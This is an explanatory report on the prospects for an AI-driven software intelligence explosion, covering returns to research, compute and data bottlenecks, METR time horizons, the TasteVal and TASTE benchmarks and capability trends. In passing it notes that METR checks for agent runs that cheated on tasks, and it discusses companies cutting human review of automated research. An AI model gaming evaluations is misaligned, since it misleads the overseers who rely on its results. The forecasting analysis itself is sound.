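We can estimate r before full automation, because people have been doing AI research for decades. We can compare how fast their effort has grown with how fast algorithms have improved.

Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate for r was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

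Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and Eth and Davidson's model assumed a fixed one. In August, Davidson and Houlden made the adjustments one at a time.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
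| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Further improvements come after the main training run | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing in number | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy discoveries that came with larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final range was 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate only slightly above 1. The adjustments they made are much larger than that margin. The first was to multiply by 2, because small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. If they had used 1.7 and kept everything else the same, the central estimate would have been almost exactly 1.

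Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates of r in 2025. Their central values for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9, and the 90 percent range for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress. However, the averages they use imply that doubling the workforce makes progress about 2.6 times faster, as if each researcher became more productive when more were added. With the same r and Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3, the tenfold speed-up would take about forty doublings instead of eight or nine.

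Ho and Whitfill think the data are too poor to show whether r is above or below 1. Their estimate for language models measures effort by counting papers on language, but some of the most useful ideas came from elsewhere. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on a technique inspired by image recognition. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power, it grew slightly faster than algorithmic efficiency, which would put r just under 1. But this measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

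Measuring the improvement in algorithms is no easier. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main phase of training small models, to tenfold a year, for all methods combined. If research effort triples every year, r is about 0.4 at the low estimate and about 2.1 at the high one. Past efficiency gains may also have depended on larger computers, in which case r would be lower than these figures if the stock of chips were fixed.

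Even perfect historical data might be a poor guide to the effects of automated research, which could multiply the research workforce many times over within a few years. Economists developed this type of equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in five minutes, but some experiments can't start until others finish.

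### Is the loop strong enough yet?

AI could set off an acceleration before it does all the research. Cunningham and eight other economists ask how much a small improvement in algorithms raises AI's capabilities, how much those capabilities add to research effort, and how much that effort then improves algorithms. If the combined effect is more than proportional, progress will keep accelerating even without more people or chips. When AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, this condition is the same as r being above 1.

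They estimate that for the loop to sustain an acceleration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, they put the actual gain at around 9 percent since coding agents arrived. This suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough, although they see ample evidence that the gain has been increasing. The engineers' reports could easily be wrong, which would make the 9 percent wrong too. In a note on the work for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

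### How to measure r better

Ho and Whitfill think we would learn more from experiments than from further analysis of old data. One set would control training data and algorithms separately to test how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, a software explosion would be less likely. Another would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each of them discovers. A third would train models of many sizes to see whether improvements found in small runs still work in large ones. These experiments would test the assumptions behind existing estimates of r, though they wouldn't measure r directly. The most informative test would be at the scale of the largest models, and only a few companies can afford to run it.

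Those companies could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues want to see how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising inside each company, and how each divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AI to do research. They found no public data on how much goes to running AI. If efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives r. But that estimate would describe a period when people still did much of the research and the supply of chips was growing quickly.

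## Could limits on computing power, data or time stop the speed-up?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and training takes chips. A company that added a million automated researchers could think of far more experiments, but it would have no more chips to run them on. The researchers could make each experiment more efficient, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow, because each new idea would take more experiments to find than the last.

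Tom Davidson thinks the best objection to a software intelligence explosion is that a lack of computing power could prevent it. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he concludes that a shortage of chips might not matter much until an explosion was well under way. The disagreement is largely about how well extra research labour can make up for the shortage.

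### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. Here the inputs are research labour, L, and experiment compute, K, which is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. The output, Y, is the pace of software progress. The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^a × L^(1 − a)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power. If K stays fixed, each extra unit of labour speeds up progress by less than the one before, but the total speed-up has no upper limit. If a is one half, for example, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.2 times faster, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times faster.

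The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is more general:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace the other. At exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour could substitute for extra chips. Below 1, they are complements. ρ is then negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the fixed supply of chips caps the pace of progress.

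The table shows how many times faster progress would become with a fixed supply of chips and equal weights on the two inputs.

| Research labour | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times as much | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 million times as much | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

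The first three columns are close together with ten times as much labour but far apart with a thousand times as much, so we might not be able to tell from the early stages of automation which one is right.

The elasticity also changes the threshold for an explosion. If σ is above 1, r, the returns to research, still has to exceed 1. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), labour is only part of research effort, so r has to exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, growth can't keep accelerating unless it would do so even with a constant human staff, which seems unlikely. But even with a ceiling, there could be a large temporary speed-up. At 32 times the current pace, a company would make a year's progress in under two weeks.

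### Two estimates that conflict

Sceptics often take their value of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a ceiling of roughly six times the current pace. Davidson reports that economists' estimates across the economy imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times that pace.

He gives several reasons to distrust these numbers. The studies mostly cover cases where labour per machine varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Studies over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. These points weaken the case for any particular ceiling, but they don't show that AI research has none.

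In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power was getting much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, to measure how far the companies shifted from staff towards computing power in response. They estimated σ at 2.58, well inside the range where labour can replace chips.

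They repeated the calculation assuming that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. This time they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each company could run, rather than its raw computing power. The estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

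The results conflict because computation got cheaper while frontier-sized experiments got more expensive, even relative to wages. In both calculations, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If they did so as its price fell, they were probably using it in place of something else, but if the price was rising, they probably couldn't do without it.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, but the second estimate depends on how that number changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest an easy way to learn more, which is for companies to ask their research managers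 how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Algorithms that need bigger computers

Some algorithms help little until a company can use them at large scale. For example, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that efficiency in the main phase of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, training would become about 8 times more efficient over five years at small scale and 98 times more efficient at the frontier.

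Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case to show how this could stop an explosion. In it, capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

However, companies may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they kept buying larger computers. If their supply of chips had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that worked well on the chips they had. We can't settle this from the historical record, because computing power was growing quickly throughout.

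### Running out of data

Models also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that, on present trends, the internet won't provide enough new data after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of AI improvement. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, companies have partly solved this by having models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research suits this approach well, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it works better. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading company said he was using AI to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

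Data shortages are therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop AI from getting better at AI research. In biology, for example, feedback from experiments is slower and more expensive than in AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that robots might learn to do all physical work from enough recordings of human perception, but that automated AI researchers could not collect those recordings.

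It is less clear how much of past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who attributes most algorithmic progress to data, and an earlier paper arguing that most of it came from learning more from the same data. If better data produced most of the progress, some of the gains may be hard to repeat, because a company can filter the bad text out of its training data only once. However, AI might keep producing new material for later stages of training.

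### Work that has to wait

Some research has to happen in order. If five experiments take three weeks each, and each depends on the result of the one before, the series takes fifteen weeks however many researchers or copies of the same AI are available. Better researchers might need only three of the experiments, and more efficient software might shorten each one.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speed-up, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If people still do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Some participants at Toner and colleagues' workshop expected this kind of limit. They thought AI would write code and run experiments but not invent whole research programmes or operate data centres.

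The maximum speed-up rises if AI keeps taking over tasks that people still do. Cutting the human share from a tenth to a twentieth doubles it from ten times to twenty times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both increasing the AI labour a company gets from its chips and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such limits, but they found no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

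Human review could also hold research back. Suppose AI finishes a project in one day and people take four days to check it before the next one starts. Making the AI ten times faster would only shorten the cycle from 5 days to 4.1. People may also take a long time to decide which projects get chips. Hyperdimensional describes this process as bureaucratic, political and much harder to automate than coding.

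But a company can shorten a review, unlike a training run, simply by checking less. Toner and colleagues expect automation to leave less time for human review, partly because leading companies are under strong pressure to move fast. Review would slow a takeoff only as long as companies chose to keep it or governments required it.

### Chips, power and money

The supply of chips is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, AI chips that Google designs, show no such lull. Their total computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

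Capacity for running AI agents has grown even faster. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026), Epoch AI attributes the growth largely to newer chips and expects it to slow. This capacity determines how many automated researchers a company could run, but those researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

The largest data centres have grown quickly too. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading system in March 2025 needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, and that its hardware cost $7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a more recent record holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic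 in New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost about $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken it.

This growth would be hard to sustain for four more years. If the largest site started at one gigawatt and its power demand doubled every ten months, it would need about 28 gigawatts by the end of that period, enough for 23 million households. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading systems doubled every year. At that rate, the cost of a leading site would rise from $35 billion to $560 billion in four years. Companies might spread the work over several sites, but they would still have to find the power and the money.

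Much of the money comes from investors rather than revenue, so spending could fall quickly if investors lost confidence. Cunningham and colleagues also report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Memory chips are another constraint. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. Doubling that share would use everything that existing factories make.

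### If computing power slows down first

A slowdown would matter most if it came before AI could do the research. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, roughly twice as fast as chip supply is growing now. If both trends continued, the share of the world's chips used by the largest training run would double each year, rising, for example, from 2 percent to 32 percent in four years. Training runs will therefore probably have to grow more slowly at some point, unless companies make them last much longer or chip production speeds up.

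In Open Philanthropy's takeoff model, AI that can do all tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of them. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, crossing that gap takes 3.4 years. It takes 5.1 years if training compute only doubles each year, and 8.4 years if it stops growing. These figures leave out any acceleration from AI's own research. They also assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, which is optimistic if researchers need more chips to find and use better algorithms.

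Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity in 2026, uses a Cobb-Douglas formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45. With these weights, tripling computing power every year raises total research input about 1.6-fold a year. If computing power stopped growing, research labour would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year to keep research input rising at the same rate. A company would struggle to hire people that fast, but AI that could do most of the research might supply the labour. A chip shortage could therefore delay the automation of research by years, but slow a company much less if it had already automated its research.

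Recent progress has not followed chip supply closely. Growth in new computing capacity fell sharply after 2023, but time horizons began growing faster around 2024. This is only weak evidence that progress can withstand a slowdown in computing growth, because companies were still benefiting from the chips they had bought during the earlier surge.

### Getting more from the same chips

Automated researchers could respond to a shortage of computing power by running smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale reliably predicted what works at full scale, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized experiment. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed reduction in experiment size gives a one-off gain and doesn't remove the limit on the speed-up. For progress to keep accelerating, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller experiments.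 Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they don't know how far this can go.

More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. If it uses the gain to make its frontier models more capable, it can't run more experiments at the frontier. But it could keep its best model at the same level for a while and use the gain for experiments.

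In the Forethought note, Davidson argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the main limit on algorithmic progress, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. The number of researchers rose over the same period, which may have compensated for having fewer experiments. But that would mean labour can partly replace frontier experiments, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero.

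Better researchers would also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much progress would speed up if every researcher at their company were as good as the best one there, rather than the median. Their median guess was a factor of six. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times the current pace is implausible, and he doubts that it is below thirty. These are only intuitions about a workforce nobody has seen, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably believe in a lower ceiling.

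AI could also increase the supply of computing power. It already helps design chips and might eventually run the robots that make them. But newly designed chips still have to be manufactured, so this would add little computing power during a takeoff that lasted only a few months. Over several years it could add a great deal, especially if better AI also earned companies more money to spend on chips.

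Davidson's best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1. He expects a shortage of chips to have little effect early in an explosion but possibly a large one later. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. The shortage might begin to matter sooner than he suggests. At the low end of his range, a thousand times as much labour gives only a third of the speed-up it would under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), though progress would still be about ten times faster than before.

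## What do tests show about how fast AI is improving?

A chip shortage would hold back automated researchers only once AI could do most of the research. The best public evidence on how close AI is to that point comes from tests that compare AI models with human experts. METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. TasteVal, a newer benchmark, measures how well AI chooses experiments, which affects how much a company can learn from a fixed supply of chips.

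### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they finish each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores its work. METR's staff also check for runs in which the agent cheated.

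AI agents tend to succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which estimates the probability of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 10 hours and b is 0.6, the model succeeds on about 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of ten-hour tasks and 20 percent of hundred-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore about one hour.

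A model's results can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between one and a half and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. Its results on the rest varied between attempts, so running it again would have helped only with those.

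An AI with a forty-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in a week. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and the people it times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours. Each task also has to be a connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

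### Horizons that grow tenfold a year

The growth rate depends on which tasks METR uses and where the trend begins. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 and remeasured many of the models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, which made the recent trend steeper. The table shows the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

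| Start of the trend | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR published its next large update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed publicly available models. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

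At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. If it is forty hours now, it would reach 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by late 2027. In January, Cotra gave only a 20 percent chance that the horizon would exceed forty hours by the end of 2026, but by March she expected it to reach 100 hours by then.

The new doubling time is slightly longer than the 89 days METR had measured for the period since 2024. This comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but it gives no sign that the growth of horizons sped up further in 2026.

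Many people expect growth to accelerate later. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that they expect this because an AI able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. A reader replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks may still be unable to direct a million-line project over several years. METR's data up to March 2025 fitted steady exponential growth much better than a curve that shoots up towards infinity.

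### Why the longest tasks are hard to measure

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. The newsletter Understanding AI explained in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its longest task at the time would have taken a person about 30 hours, while Todd estimated from other benchmarks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a horizon of about 40 hours.

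Longer tasks solve this problem, but it is harder to measure how long people take to do them. Timing three experts on a forty-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts may fail. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the others. Most of the human times in the November collection are also estimates.

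*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in these times could affect the results. An error as large as the typical difference between two experts would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the true figure for a forty-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

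The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all the tasks are twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones could change the growth rate. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, whose quick times would make those tasks look too short. Horizons would then be growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

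Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally difficult for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons passed through this range between early 2023, when GPT-4's was about three and a half minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore be a product of the scale. This can't explain growth since then, because horizons are now far above 30 minutes.

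### Tasks without a quick check

Researchers measure time horizons mainly on tasks that a program can score, which are also the tasks that companies can most easily train models to do. It is much harder to train a model to choose a research direction that might take a year to produce results.

METR's November update also included a few tasks that call for this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's staff judged. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

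Press accounts of the evaluation task are harder to interpret. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, but also that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use in its own research. Faisal's account supports this reading, since it describes the failure as not producing a design good enough for METR to use. Either way, the best model is now close to the bar, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it.

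That is an improvement, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to measure a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Horizons in companies' daily work also appear far shorter than METR's chart suggests, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

### How well does AI choose experiments?

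*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from the results, which is one part of research judgement. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

In each task, a human expert or an AI model acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The researcher then plans the next experiment, and so on until they have used 40 hours of computation on one H100, an AI chip, or five days have passed. The coding agent is the same in every run, so a model gains no advantage from being a better programmer than the experts.

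Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read about the subject beforehand but didn't let them use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn take the weaker run's final score and measure how long the stronger run took to reach it. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay.

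The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95 percent range 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure because there are only eight tasks, and a model's results often differ enormously from one task to another.

Yet the models' final scores in the same runs show no clear acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends may differ because experts make most of their progress early in a run. Suppose an expert reaches 90 points in ten hours, then needs until hour 40 to reach 100. A model that reaches 90 points in 40 hours is a quarter as efficient as the expert, while a model that reaches 100 in that time is equally efficient. The second model's score is only 11 percent higher, but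 its measured efficiency is four times as high. Some of the recent acceleration in efficiency might therefore come from models reaching the part of the scale where experts need a lot of time for small gains in score.

Those savings would still matter to a company short of chips, because it could get the same results sooner on the hardware it has. But they are weaker evidence that AI's research ability has suddenly started improving four or five times as fast.

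The models also worked differently from the experts. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned a weak idea partway through.

Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' submitted solutions, and found none with a component new to the research literature. The more efficient runs mostly combined known methods, as did about 72 percent of the experts' solutions. Another 20 percent of the experts' solutions adjusted an existing recipe, and 8 percent changed the structure of a known method. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can compete with experts at this kind of work, but weak evidence about which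 is more likely to invent a new method.

### Good experiments, poor judgement of proposals

Models did much worse on a test with a similar name. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and counted the one that experienced researchers preferred as correct. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way, so the model may be barely better than guessing.

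AI can beat experts on TasteVal and still do badly on TASTE because the two tests measure different parts of research. In TasteVal, people have already chosen the problem, and each experiment produces a score that the researcher can learn from. Trying a poor idea wastes a few hours. In TASTE, the model has to judge whether a project is promising before anyone has tried it.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much models depend on feedback by hiding the models' scores on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts used for comparison could see their scores, and might also have done worse without them.

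Both models lost about half their efficiency or slightly more, and the newer one kept most of its lead. This suggests that AI could be improving as quickly at work with poor feedback as with good feedback, but from a lower starting point. If so, weak results today would mean a delay of some months rather than a lasting barrier. However, nobody has shown this for choosing research problems, and TASTE doesn't measure change over time.

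TASTE also treats researchers' preferences as the right answers. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the comparisons the researchers felt confident about, but confident researchers can still be wrong about which projects will succeed. Carrying out the proposals and comparing the results would be a better test, but slow and expensive.

The gap between these tests matters for a takeoff because it means AI could speed up research considerably while people still decide what to work on. A company whose staff choose good problems could use AI to find solutions with fewer experiments. Letting current models set the whole research programme would be much riskier.

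### Do public models show an acceleration?

Public models have improved faster since early 2024 than before, at least in programming and mathematics. It is much less clear that progress sped up again in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. Answers in them are easy to check, and companies have deliberately trained their models to improve at them. The WeirdML V2 benchmark, on which models can't use outside tools, does not show the same acceleration. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

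The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a broader picture because it combines many benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and four ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also has a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 leads it by 167 to 164 on the software version.

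TasteVal gives a rough idea of the recent pace, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared their efficiency figures with both release dates and ECI scores. Before December 2025, efficiency doubled every 14 months, or every 15.7 ECI points, which implies that leading models gained about 1.1 points a month. Since then it has doubled every three months, or every 4.6 points, which implies about 1.5 points a month. This suggests that general progress sped up by a little over a third, far less than gains in experimental efficiency did. Both recent figures have wide margins of error, so even this increase is uncertain.

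AI is also getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra matches Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding tests at less than half the cost per task. But on a broader index, it does no better than GPT-5.6 Sol and costs more, because its higher prices outweigh the savings from using fewer tokens.

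Lower costs could strengthen the feedback loop if they let a company run more AI systems as researchers on the same chips. But prices can also fall because chips improve or companies accept smaller profits. And a steady fall in the cost of matching an old test score doesn't show that progress in the best models is speeding up.

Todd reports that Claude Mythos, released in spring 2026, was roughly on the existing ECI trend, but represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Some people saw the release as the start of a new acceleration. Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were random variation or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model, and a company can't keep making increases of that size every two months.

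Benchmark scores don't show whether gains come from a larger training run or better research, so telling whether AI is causing the speed-up requires evidence from inside the companies. The pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled since October 2025, according to a METR assessment discussed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

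## Is a decisive breakthrough still missing?

Most sceptics about a near-term takeoff accept that AI has improved steadily as companies have trained larger models on more data, but they think a takeoff needs something this approach hasn't delivered. They don't all agree on what is missing. The usual candidates are learning on the job, learning from few examples, inventing new concepts, and working well when nobody can quickly check the result.

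### What sceptics think is lacking

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains why learning on the job depends on learning from few examples. New employees often take six months to become useful because they have to learn how their workplace operates. A language model starts each session with only what it learned in training, and it loses whatever it picks up when the session ends.

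A company could let the model keep a growing record of its work in its context, the text it can consult while answering. But each token (a word or part of a word) added to the record takes more memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes per token, so a record of a million tokens takes 320 gigabytes. The company could instead update the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Patel thinks that during training, models learn about a millionth as efficiently as people do, so this would take far more examples than one workplace can supply. Cursor, which makes coding tools, does keep updating the model that suggests programmers' next edits, but that model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same goal.

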